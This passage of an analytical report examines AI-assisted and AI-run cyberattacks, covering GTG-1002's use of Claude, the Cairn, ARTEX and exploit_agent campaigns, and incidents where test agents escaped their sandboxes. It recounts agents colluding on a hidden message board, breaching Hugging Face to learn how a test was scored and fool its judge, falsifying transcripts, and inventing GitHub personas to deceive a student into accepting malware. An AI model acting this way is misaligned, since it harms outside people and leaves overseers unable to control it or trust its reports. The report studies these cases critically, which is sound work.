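3. Claude looked for software flaws, wrote exploits for them and tested whether they would work. An operator read its findings and decided whether to go ahead with the break-in.
4. Inside the network, Claude collected passwords and other credentials, worked out what each of them opened, and used them for lateral movement. Operators reviewed the credentials and authorised their use on particularly sensitive systems.
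5. Claude searched databases, extracted data and sorted it by its value as intelligence. An operator approved the final choice of what to take.
6. Claude wrote up the attack, which it had been documenting throughout, so that a different operator could continue it. The group seems to have handed its access to other teams for longer operations.

The human operators made few decisions, but these included which organisation to attack, whether to break in and what to steal. This made them approvers on Feng and colleagues' scale of autonomy. Claude could also continue an attack over several days without an operator having to reconstruct where it had stopped. Older models tended to lose track during such long tasks.

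### The claim that AI did 80 to 90% of the work

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work of carrying out the attacks, and that people contributed 10 to 20% of the total effort. It bases this on the pace and pattern of the activity. At its peak, the group's software made thousands of requests, several per second, which is far faster than anyone can type. Claude also took in much more data than it wrote, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it was analysing stolen files rather than explaining things to an operator.

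These observations are good evidence that nobody directed each action. They are weaker evidence for a percentage, because Anthropic does not define what it is a percentage of. It could be the number of actions, the hours they took or the skill they needed. The report does give times for two examples:

| Task | Claude's work | Operator's review |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1 to 4 hours | 2 to 10 minutes |
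| Searching and copying a database | 2 to 6 hours | 5 to 20 minutes |

If the short times in each row are paired with each other, and the long times likewise, the operator accounted for between 3% and 5% of the total time. This is lower than Anthropic's figure of 10 to 20%, presumably because the operators also had to choose targets and start each campaign. But time is a poor measure of importance, because an operator can make the most consequential choice in a campaign, such as whether to attack a government agency, in two minutes.

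The percentage also depends on the baseline. The group relied overwhelmingly on open-source security tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, which did a lot of work unattended long before AI agents existed. Claude's contribution was to choose which tool to run, read the result and decide what to do next. In a later analysis that supports this view, Anthropic gave GTG-1002 the maximum risk score of 100, although the group had used about as many techniques as medium-risk attackers. Anthropic concluded that the attack stood out because an AI agent coordinated those techniques.

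Claude was also unreliable, often overstating what it had found and sometimes making things up. It claimed to have credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as an important discovery. Anthropic calls this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks, since somebody had to check every result. A false password is easy to catch because it fails when someone tries it, although the failed login may alert the victim. Noticing that a "secret" document was already on a public website is much harder. A review of two to ten minutes leaves little time for such checks. Either the operators also checked results outside those reviews, and people did more of the work than the examples suggest, or they let some errors through.

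The report names no victims, gives no evidence for the attribution to China and lists no network addresses or other traces that outside researchers could compare with their own records. It also does not explain how Anthropic confirmed the successful intrusions, which matters because the attacker's software reported false successes. Anthropic has a commercial interest too, since it sells Claude to security teams and ends the report by recommending AI for defence. But a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which its product breaks into government agencies. Anthropic had records of what the operators asked and what Claude did, so its account of the method deserves more confidence than its account of what happened inside the victims' networks.

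### The Cairn campaign and the price of a breach

GTG-1002 had to build the software that coordinated its agents. By the autumn of 2026, an attacker could download such software for free. Some of it was made for penetration testing, in which a company lets specialists attack its systems to find weak points. One of these programs, Cairn, has agents that observe their surroundings, assess what they have learned, choose an action and carry it out. Its creator, who uses the name le1xia0, says he built it to solve problems and not to attack anyone.

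The hacker who spent about $5,000 on attacks with very short instructions was using Cairn. According to HuffPost Greece's summary of a Reuters investigation, the hacker was a Chinese speaker who began on 25 September and targeted online shops in the United States, Canada, Australia and Japan. The agents ran on DeepSeek models and Claude Code. They attacked more than 1,200 websites, at a cost of roughly $4 each, and got into those of more than 100 companies, or about one in twelve.

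Snorre Fagerland, of the security firm NorForge, could watch all this as it happened because the hacker's copy of Cairn was open to the internet. In one case the agents found no flaw in a large company's main application. They searched for systems connected to it, found a control panel that anyone could reach, and ran malicious commands through it after hours of attempts. Fagerland considered the methods amateurish, although finding another way in would count as good recovery from a failed step on a cyber range.

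The victims' replies suggest that many of these breaches were minor. Reuters identified the agricultural machinery maker Deere, the appliance maker SharkNinja and the engine maker Cummins among the victims. Deere said it had fixed the problem and had no sign that anyone reached sensitive information. SharkNinja said the hacker affected only a secondary page with user manuals. Cummins was investigating an attack on a site run by an outside partner. Companies have a reason to play down such incidents, but a cheap, indiscriminate attack could plausibly reach something like a page of manuals. Fagerland's estimate of $50 per breach is therefore the cost of getting into any company system, however minor, and is a poor guide to the cost of stealing something valuable.

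Other criminals did more damage. Fagerland saw one hacker steal a huge amount of credit card data, while another tried to get AI agents to rob a cryptocurrency exchange. In September the Israeli firm Gambit Security recorded a campaign in which attackers used AI agents to breach 25 companies and steal at least 600,000 credit cards.

### ARTEX

The most widely used of these programs is ARTEX. A developer with the username Autumn-27 published it in July 2026, and attackers had adopted it by August. Greig (2026), in *FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'*, reports that the developer has been identified as Li Puhua, a Chinese cybersecurity engineer. On 8 October Li acknowledged that malicious people had abused the program, denied responsibility for their crimes and took it offline. By then others had copied it, and a research company has since found more than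 130 variants, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese, North Korean Hackers Adopt ARTEX AI Offensive Framework*.

The operator of ARTEX sets the limits of the target. One AI model breaks the task into objectives that the software can verify, "planner" and "worker" agents work out the steps and perform them, and another agent reports the results to the operator. In principle, verifiable objectives address the problem that GTG-1002 had with invented results, because the software can check whether an agent really has access to a machine without relying on the agent's own report. ARTEX also has a dashboard where, according to Shivam's *ARTEX explained*, the operator can watch the agents and intervene. An attack with ARTEX may therefore be almost unattended or closely supervised, and investigators can't tell which from the software alone.

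On 13 November the FBI issued an alert about ARTEX, most of which Hays Post's *FBI warning* (2026) reprints. The alert describes attacks on financial, government, defence, energy, healthcare and other organisations around the world. Researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet, although a panel shows only that somebody installed the program, not that they attacked anyone with it. Attackers can connect ARTEX to models from many developers. Chinese models were the most common on the attackers' installations that investigators examined, especially the DeepSeek Flash family, which was capable enough, was fairly cheap and had no visible safeguards against this use. Attackers seem to have cared more about low prices and a lack of safeguards than about having the best available model.

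iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* lists the main campaigns:

- Storm-0940, a group aligned with China, attacked customers of ConnectWise, a company that makes software for managing other companies' computers. It tried to get into more than 2,250 customers' Microsoft 365 environments, and the security firm Huntress found at least 162 that it had compromised.
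- Vapor Panda, a Chinese espionage group, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations in 14 countries and compromised at least nine, according to the security firm CrowdStrike.
- A Chinese-speaking attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code against the South Korean banks Shinhan, KB Kookmin and Hana, and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people.
- South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organisations. The suspects allegedly stole about 8.2 million records, mostly with ARTEX.

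Storm-0940 compromised about 7% of the customers it tried and Vapor Panda between 4 and 5% of its targets, close to the 8% in the Cairn campaign. These figures are only roughly comparable, since "compromised" may mean a single account in one case and a web page in another, and both ARTEX figures are minimums. Still, the agents failed against most of their targets in all three campaigns, and the attackers did well because each attempt took little effort.

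The FBI warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical expertise run complicated attacks. Skilled groups also use it. Help Net Security's *Chinese and North Korean state hackers add ARTEX AI framework* (2026) reports that Microsoft has seen six groups adopt it, including the Chinese group Salt Typhoon. By December 2024, well before ARTEX existed, Salt Typhoon had broken into at least eight American telecommunications companies and intercepted the calls and texts of people in government and politics. Microsoft found that ARTEX uses only existing tools and techniques, so it mainly saves labour for groups that already know how to break into networks.

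### exploit_agent

Three days after the FBI's alert, Google published what it considers the first fully automated case. The system on the exposed server, which Google named exploit_agent, used updates for popular web applications to create attacks. It combined several AI agents and used both models from leading developers and models running on its operator's own machines.

Google found data stolen from victims on the same server. It also found scripts for exploring a network, guessing passwords and installing webshells, which are hidden programs that let an intruder control a web server. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. Otto explains that Google calls the operators Russian-speaking because their code contains Russian comments, but it does not name a group or a state. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* quotes a comment that calls the system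 a "pilot", so the operators may still have been testing it.

NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google does not give the number of victims or establish that an exploit written by exploit_agent produced the stolen data. Without that link, the case is not conclusive, because the operators also had a script for guessing passwords and could have stolen some of the data that way. The software's makers had already fixed the flaws, so a site that had installed the update was safe from that exploit.

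Another reason to question how well exploit_agent worked is that AI can write exploits that do not work. On 21 October, developers fixed two flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. Within days, hundreds of supposed exploits for them appeared online. Most did not work, and AI had probably written them. An automated system can fail at the same rate, but it has an advantage over the people who posted those exploits because it launches its own and can see whether they succeed.

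### Rival claims of a "first"

In November 2025, Anthropic reported what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack carried out by an AI largely without human intervention, though human operators still approved the main steps. Google's *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, from May 2026, announced the first zero-day exploit that the company believed an attacker had developed with AI. Google's claim covers only the development of the exploit, so it would hold even if people had planned to do everything else themselves.

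In November 2026, Google claimed that attackers had automated the discovery and exploitation of flaws "without a human in the loop for the first time". Otto reports this as an attack that AI ran from end to end with no person involved, but Google's statement covers only getting in, which is one stage of an intrusion. The server also held scripts for later stages, but a person may have been needed to run them.

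Google's own forecast also suggests the narrower reading. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* reports that the company expects sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks within three to six months, so it probably did not think it had just found one. Google's website used a bolder headline, *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026), on a page that introduced the findings to a general audience and also promoted the company's AI security products.

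The Cairn hacker is arguably an earlier example, since his agents had been breaking into websites with very little instruction since September. But he told his agents to attack, whereas exploit_agent could begin a new attack whenever a software maker released an update. In both cases, a person had set up the system and wanted the result. The three announcements describe real progress, from agents that waited for approval at each main step to a system that could break in without it, but none of them establishes that an AI has carried out a whole sophisticated intrusion alone.

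### Speed in exchange for stealth

ARTEX attacks can be very fast. In one, Storm-0940 went from choosing a target to gaining administrator-level access in less than three hours. In another case that Microsoft studied, an agent searched a public code-sharing site for passwords that programmers had left by mistake, and five minutes later it was taking data from a company's cloud storage. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* describes attackers whose agents broke into a cloud system, then planned, built and carried out a mass theft of credentials, all within six hours.

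They are also noisy. Storm-0940 tried common passwords on many accounts, producing more than 151,000 failed sign-ins, with a peak of 2,900 a minute. ARTEX does not hide its activity by default, and its bursts of requests and rapid retries are easy to see in a company's records. Google's observation that such tools give up stealth for speed applies to the whole class, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reached the same conclusion on 24 November. It explained that the agents interact with almost everything they find, whereas an experienced intruder would presumably touch only what was useful.

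A noisy attack can still succeed if it is over before anyone responds. The FBI warns that ARTEX's traffic may trigger alerts but that defenders have little time to act on them. Knowing when the security team goes home would help even in an attack like this. The Bangladesh Bank thieves timed their orders for a weekend, and an attack that takes three hours would fit into a single night. No published account of ARTEX describes an attacker who chose the hour this way.

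Learning a staff process seems to take patience, though some of that is due to the limits of human readers. The Carbanak thieves spent two to four months inside each bank, and the AI in the warehouse case reads for three weeks. But a company that has kept its emails and payment logs has already recorded several months of its routine. An agent could copy those records in one night and study them afterwards on its own machines, without having to watch anyone at work.

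The attacker would still have to wait for the right moment, since the false payment at the company with 200 payments has to arrive at the end of a quarter and the maintenance request on a Monday. If the theft of the records set off an alarm, the company may have changed its passwords, warned its employees and appointed a second approver by then. So an attacker who plans to deceive the staff mostly needs to stay undetected between learning the routine and using it. GTG-1002 came closer to this than the later campaigns did, since it kept its access for days and apparently passed it to other teams.

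The tools are noisy now, but Google expects them to become stealthier, and the National Cyber Security Centre warns that future tools may have stealth built in. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest that better models will not automatically make the tools stealthier.

The published cases are also a biased sample. Researchers learned about exploit_agent and the Cairn campaign because the attackers left their servers open to the internet, and Shivam reports that the security firm Check Point studied ARTEX attacks by getting into ten badly configured installations. Anthropic detected GTG-1002 because the attack lasted so long. Someone who used an agent slowly, on a private machine with an open-weight model, would probably appear in none of these reports. The finding that today's agents are noisy is therefore well supported for the tools researchers have examined, but less so for attackers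 in general.

### What the attackers knew about staff

Most of these campaigns did not depend on knowing or deceiving employees, as far as the published accounts go.

| Campaign | Main ways in | Signs that the attackers studied staff | Signs that they deceived staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Software flaws and stolen credentials | None reported, though Claude sorted stolen files by value | None reported |
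| Cairn hacker | Flaws in websites | None reported | None reported |
| ARTEX campaigns | Guessed or exposed passwords, suppliers' access, software flaws | None reported | False video against identity checks at cryptocurrency exchanges |
| exploit_agent | Flaws that updates had already fixed | None reported | None reported |

The attackers had little need for deception because so many sites were easy to break into. If one site in twelve has a flaw that an agent can find for a few dollars, sending a deceptive message to a warehouse manager takes extra work for little benefit.

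According to the FBI, ARTEX's agents can map which organisations trust each other, break into a weaker supplier and move from there to the supplier's customers. The ConnectWise attack followed this pattern. Knowing which organisations trust each other also matters in the warehouse case, where the AI enters through a supplier but then has to learn who approves maintenance visits and persuade her to approve one. Storm-0940 tried to sign in to the customers' systems directly, so it didn't need to learn anyone's habits.

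The false video in the table comes from an Amazon study that Greig describes. Attackers who used ARTEX tried to get past cryptocurrency exchanges' identity checks on customers by altering the video as they sent it. Software may do much of that checking, so this is not clear evidence that anyone deceived an employee. The attack also required no knowledge of how the exchanges' staff worked.

Another campaign more clearly combined AI with social engineering, but showed fewer signs of an AI agent. Google suspects that a North Korean group, which it calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE, set up false recruiters to approach people at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The recruiters' photographs carried SynthID, an invisible watermark that Google adds to images made with its AI. The recruiters sent their targets to a fake meeting site and got them to run a "diagnostic" program that let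 the attackers in. The approach resembles the false job interview that the attackers used before the theft from Binance in October 2026.

Once inside, the group exploited the fact that many programmers start an AI coding assistant every working day. Help Net Security reports that the group changed the settings of Claude Code on the victims' systems so that starting the program would install a backdoor, a hidden way for the attackers to return. The group also named some of its passes for unauthorized access after Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, so that anyone who saw them in a list would take them for a normal part of the system.

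The attack relied more on knowledge of a profession's habits than of one company's staff process. The group would have needed to know only that programmers use certain tools, not who approves what. But the intruder still used people's ordinary work to carry out part of the attack, as the Carbanak thieves did with the banks' payment routines. Google found AI in the photographs, but the accounts of its report do not suggest that an agent planned the intrusion or carried it out. People seem to have supplied the understanding of programmers' habits.

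### Firms as attackers

No company is known to have carried out any of these campaigns, though some make or sell the tools used in them. In November, ThreatBook, a Chinese security company, said it owned ARTEX and began selling a professional version. Microsoft does not link ThreatBook to the attacks. Penetration-testing programs have lawful buyers, and selling one is not evidence that the seller has broken into anything. However, the FBI lists the commercial version as one reason attackers will continue to have access to ARTEX.

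Google found a contractor building a system to run more than 100,000 social media accounts. AI models made new accounts look human by browsing and scrolling for a while before the accounts posted any political messages. The contractor's instructions to the models showed that it planned to sell the system to its own government and to foreign clients. This is the closest case to a hired attacker, but the system was built to deceive the public and involved no intrusion.

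A similar contractor could sell intrusions, and outsiders would struggle to recognise it. Investigators usually have the attacker's tools, the language of the code comments, the servers and a list of targets. On that evidence, a contractor working for a government looks much like the government's own hackers, and one working for a company may look like an ordinary criminal. The Russian comments in exploit_agent's code suggest that its operators speak Russian, but they don't show whether anyone was paying them.

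## Have AI systems attacked networks without being told to?

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models, disclosed an intrusion. It knew that AI agents had carried out the attack but not who had sent them. The agents were OpenAI's, and nobody had sent them to attack Hugging Face. OpenAI had been testing their hacking skills inside its own research network, and it took another four days to realise that they were responsible.

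No other attack by a rogue AI has such detailed public records. A second case, in an AISI test later that month, did less damage, but an AI agent lied to people to get its code approved, which did not happen in the first case.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running its agents on ExploitGym, the test in which a model must write an exploit for a known flaw and retrieve a flag as proof. It was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model of similar size, which it had trained to be highly persistent. OpenAI had turned off some of the usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

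*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Wijk and Cotra work for the research organisation METR, and Greenblatt for another, Redwood Research. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining its records.

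The agents got out through flaws in an internal service that supplied them with software, and they used the same service as a message board to share discoveries and divide up the work. About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face users' working credentials exposed online. Early the next day, a Saturday, an agent used a specially prepared dataset to make Hugging Face's servers reveal private information. By that afternoon the agents could run their own code on the servers. Less than 13 hours later, they had administrative control in several clusters (groups of machines that work together).

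According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents ran code on 41 units of the live system that processes datasets. They downloaded four private code repositories and some private data, including material from CyberGym, another hacking test. They collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts and internal messaging platform. They changed one private repository and proposed adding the change to the main version of the code, but the change never reached a product that people use. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had tampered with its public models and datasets.

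Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that it could recover about 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Most of these actions failed (Fortune, 2026), but nobody noticed the agents in time to prevent the intrusion.

The agents could have learned from the messaging platform who approves what at Hugging Face, but the published accounts do not describe any agent doing this or deceiving an employee. The agents had enough technical routes into the network that they did not need to deceive anyone.

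### How the two companies found out

Hugging Face uses a language model to pick out the security alerts that deserve attention. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that several signals together revealed the intrusion. The company cut off the attackers on Monday 13 July, closed the flaws they had used to get in, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches staff within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had slowed its response. Unlike the Bangladesh Bank thieves, who chose a weekend deliberately, the agents probably did not plan the timing, which depended on when OpenAI began its test and when they happened to find a way in.

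Hugging Face's staff tried to analyze the log of the attack with commercial AI models, but the models refused because the log was full of real attack commands and their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then used GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, which has few restrictions. Running it on their own machines, they finished in hours an analysis that would usually have taken days.

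OpenAI had more warning than Hugging Face but made less use of it. As early as May, its staff had seen an agent use an improvised message board and reach the internet. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network, but the staff on call advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the software service had crashed, investigators found that agents had taken administrative control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, blocked the routes the agents had used, reported the flaw to the service's maker and resumed its hacking tests on 7 July. The next day, the agents got out using a different flaw.

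After reading about the intrusion, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about strange activity inside OpenAI's network led its security team to files that the agents had stored elsewhere on the internet. The files contained Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI passed these on to Hugging Face, which recognised two that it had already replaced after the attack. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July.

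Before the two companies compared credentials, Hugging Face could not tell whether it was dealing with a state, a criminal group or an accident. In its first statement, the company assumed a deliberate attacker and wondered which model the attacker was using.

### The agents' motive

Hugging Face concluded from the agents' actions that they were trying to cheat on the test by stealing the solutions. Wijk and colleagues had better evidence of motive because they could read roughly 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' chains of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a problem. They concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test was scored.

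The agents had misunderstood the scoring. Within hours of finding each other, they had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without using the intended flaw. OpenAI had not included an AI judge in these runs, so an agent could have submitted the flag and passed. But the agents knew from the research paper on ExploitGym that a judge might read each transcript and reject a flag the agent had not earned. They looked for ways to fool the judge, and searched Hugging Face for records of other runs that might show how it worked.

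Stolen solutions would have been little use to many of the agents because their tasks probably had no solution. A test's designers can include a flaw without realising that nobody could exploit it. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was more than 40 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. This may be partly because an agent that cannot finish its task keeps working and has longer to look around.

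The agents knew that they were breaking the rules. They acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was unethical and outside their task, but they joined because it would help the others on the board. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that the rest could learn from the result. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% soon took part. These 533 were a small minority of all the agents that OpenAI launched, and most of the others presumably never found the board.

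At least one agent refused to take part in the attack after working out that another agent had probably uploaded malicious datasets, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the version of the report on the forum LessWrong.

This account of the motive is the best available, but it has some weaknesses:

- AI did much of the reading. The transcripts were so long that the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search and classify them, and they describe such help as often unreliable.
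- Some transcripts were false in places. The agents had learned to make a transcript show a different action from the one they took, and the investigators found this in about 7% of the transcripts. The examples they saw were small tests, but they could not rule out larger ones.
- OpenAI chose the period under investigation and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators say that it removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note it.

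A commenter on the LessWrong version thought OpenAI's terms were far too restrictive for it to take credit for an independent investigation, and suggested that the law should require access after serious incidents, like the access American investigators have after a plane crash. Wijk and colleagues admit that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some decisions about the text. But they stand by their findings, which are unflattering to OpenAI.

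### The false contributors on GitHub

Less than two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face ended, AISI was comparing two versions of a cyber range. This time AISI let the agents use the internet to download tools, and the developers' filters against hacking were off. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of those runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the test, on the live internet.

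| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went outside the test in about one run in five, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35 runs. These rates are only a rough guide because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on the internet, and agents in later runs found and used them.

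The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. According to Gooding, in *UK Cyber Test*, a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for terms connected with the fictional company in the range. Some of them happened to match two real developers and a real piece of software, none of which had anything to do with AISI. The agent concluded that a computer in the range would automatically download the next version of this software, so hiding malicious code in that version would give it a way in. Tampering with software to compromise its users is called a supply-chain attack.

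The software was myNetwork, a network scanning program on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. Anyone could propose a change to it, but only its maintainer could accept one. Using an account named miraholt31, the agent submitted what looked like a useful repair but contained malware.

Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the malware while looking for projects that would improve his CV. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, a Reuters report, describes the argument that followed. Demir posted a warning, and miraholt31 replied that the code was harmless. Then a second user, Lena Brandt, who claimed to be an engineer in Germany, agreed with miraholt31 and pressed the maintainer to accept the change. The agent was writing as both users and timed their comments to seem unconnected.

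Demir told Reuters that the replies made him wonder whether he was accusing someone unfairly. He asked Anthropic's chatbot Claude to check the code, and it confirmed his suspicions. The replies also came from an Anthropic model, though Demir assumed throughout that he was arguing with a human.

The agent also used a file-transfer service to send five messages under false names. Two carried malware, and the others urged the maintainer to accept the change. AISI could not determine whether anyone opened them. As suspicion grew, the agent edited its earlier posts and claimed the malicious code was there by accident. The maintainer refused the change "for security reasons".

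AISI found out separately, on the morning of 28 July, when its security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert. It found no evidence of harm to anyone, though some of the agents' code ran on outside machines. In another run, an agent's code executed in at least 53 isolated environments that GitHub uses to check for software updates, but it does not appear to have spread further. When GitHub suspended the account responsible, the agent appealed, pretending to be a person.

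### What the agent knew about its target

Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. It chose social engineering because it needed a person's approval, which makes this the closest documented case to the warehouse one. Before writing to the maintainers, it identified them, collected their email addresses and looked through their past activity on GitHub.

All of this information was public, and it was enough to show the agent whose approval it needed. The agent also seems to have understood how programmers who share their code usually decide what to accept. Someone proposes a repair, other people comment on it, and the maintainer decides. A maintainer who is short of time may be reassured if an independent engineer has already checked the code. The agent imitated this step in the process by inventing Lena Brandt to provide that reassurance.

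But this was a custom of the whole profession, and the accounts of the case do not suggest that the agent knew how this particular maintainer worked, such as which contributors they trusted or how closely they read a small repair. Unlike the AI in the warehouse case, it had no internal records, and miraholt31 and Lena Brandt had no history with the maintainer. An attacker with only public information can produce little more than a new account with a plausible story.

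The agent was also wrong to think its code could get it into the range, which did not use myNetwork. If the maintainer had accepted the code, any harm would have been to the program's real users.

AISI considers that in several of the 19 actions, the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being careful. That seems fair in this case, because Demir was not part of the project and had no duty to check the code, and the agent's arguments made him less confident. A single failed attempt cannot show how often such a deception would work.

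### Misconfigured tests

On 30 July, two days after AISI stopped its runs, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three real organisations during hacking tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) names the models as Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an unreleased one, and reports that the tests were misconfigured. Gooding adds that in one test Mythos 5 published malicious software on PyPI, a public library from which programmers install code. The software ran on 15 real systems and took credentials from a security company's automated scanner before PyPI removed it.

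Another case, in June, involved the online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Others involved Meta and Google in tests by the security company Irregular.

If a test is set up wrongly, a model may attack a real company instead of a simulated one. That model is still a rogue AI, but if its instructions said that everything it could reach was simulated, it did not knowingly ignore a limit. The fix may be as simple as closing an internet connection that someone left open.

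That explanation does not account for the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents had to defeat controls to reach the internet, they knew that Hugging Face was a separate company, and they described the attack in their reasoning as outside their task.

The AISI case is harder to classify. The agents were allowed to use the internet, and nobody had told them not to deceive people with it. According to the technical report, quoted in Willison (2026), it is "uncertain to what extent" the model recognised that its targets were real. The agent expected the range to download myNetwork, so it may have thought that the program and its maintainer were part of the exercise. But it also invented identities, hid its malware and rewrote its posts once someone objected. It clearly expected resistance, though it might have done the same if it believed the people it was deceiving were fictional.

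AISI has since measured similar behaviour in a full simulation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested supply-chain attack on targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's filters against hacking were off. Some of the increase may be due to skill, because Astra is a much better hacker than GPT-5.6 Sol and would have completed the attack more often even if both models had attempted it equally often. The result does show that a newer and more capable model still carried out such attacks.

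### Hostility, persistence or a bad test

Common explanations for these cases are that the AI was hostile, that it pursued its task too persistently, and that the test was badly designed.

There is little evidence that the agents wished to do harm. At Hugging Face they searched for information about their test, and their activity fell sharply once many of the runs had ended and the search had produced nothing useful about the scoring. They tried to deceive the automated scorer, but OpenAI found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. The agent on GitHub did deceive people, but it did so to get into the range. However, an agent that does not mind harming people can be dangerous even if it has no wish to harm them, and OpenAI's investigators did not examine whether the agents would have done something much more harmful if it had seemed useful.

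The tests were flawed. OpenAI gave its agents tasks that may have been impossible, and described the intrusion as the result of a rare combination of circumstances. In AISI's two most serious Mythos 5 runs, the instructions mistakenly prohibited the agent from attacking the machine that was supposed to be its first target, so it had no permitted way to begin. But AISI found that agents also went outside the test in some other runs where the instructions were correct. A person given an impossible task can report that it is impossible, and the agent that refused to join the Hugging Face attack shows that a model could decline in the same conditions.

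Training also explains some of this behaviour. Developers reward a model for completing a task, which makes it more likely to repeat whatever it did, including any cheating that went unnoticed. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent had to create a social media post with a particular time on it, although the website offered no way to set the time. The agent took control of the computer that ran the website, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that such behaviour had increased during one of the training runs behind its research model. In the July test, agents were also more likely to use the message board when their tasks were harder and when they reasoned more.

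Persistence and bad test design are parts of the same explanation. Training had taught the model to look for ways around obstacles, and the tests gave it obstacles it had no permitted way to overcome. If this is correct, the behaviour could also appear outside tests, because ordinary work often includes tasks that are harder than they look and instructions that contain mistakes. AISI says there is no clear sign of similar activity outside testing so far.

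OpenAI's later experiments give some reason for optimism. With the instructions and software that its customers use, a model was more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside its task. However, the company calls some of these results preliminary, and it has an interest in showing that its products are safe. The risk also depends on the number of agents. If 700 agents in a test would join an attack, a hundredfold reduction would leave about seven, and it took only one agent to find the credentials that the others used to get into Hugging Face. These numbers are only an illustration, because the agents at OpenAI influenced each other, and seven agents that had no contact might achieve very little.

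In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the incident "a major warning shot" and thinks it might be the last that people get. OpenAI describes a rare combination of circumstances, which suggests that a repeat is unlikely. The evidence on this point seems to favor the investigator, because AISI, using a different model and a different test, found agents attacking real targets within two weeks. The suggestion that this might be the last warning is a guess about future models, which these cases can't confirm.

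### Legal consequences

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement while it still thought that somebody had attacked it deliberately. California has sued OpenAI, and there is also an inquiry in Australia. Neither is a finding that a company broke the law.

Criminal laws against hacking do not fit these cases well because they depend on what a person intended or knew. The main American statute covers intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation, and the British one requires the person to know that the access is unauthorised. The agents' reasoning shows something close to this knowledge, but a court cannot prosecute an AI agent. The people who could be prosecuted had ordered a test, and the evidence so far indicates that they did not know their agents had gone beyond it.

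In a civil claim, a court can consider whether a company took reasonable care, without proof that it intended harm. The evidence about OpenAI's care would include what its staff knew before the attack on Hugging Face began. A critic could cite the decisions to let the test continue after the alert of 27 June and to resume hacking tests two days after staff discovered that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI could reply that it had fixed the flaws it knew about and that the agents escaped through one nobody had known about. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand at the time how much the agents were communicating.

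A similar question arises about AISI, a government body whose test led to an attempt to put malware into a private citizen's program. GitHub confirmed that some of the agent's actions had violated its terms of service, and suspended the false accounts. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the users it had contacted. Demir was shocked when AISI told him he had been arguing with an AI.

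## Could a rogue AI sustain its own campaign?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face and the GitHub project ran on computers that OpenAI and AISI controlled, and they stopped running when their tests ended. To keep attacking for months against the wishes of everyone responsible for it, an AI would need somewhere else to run and a reason to move there.

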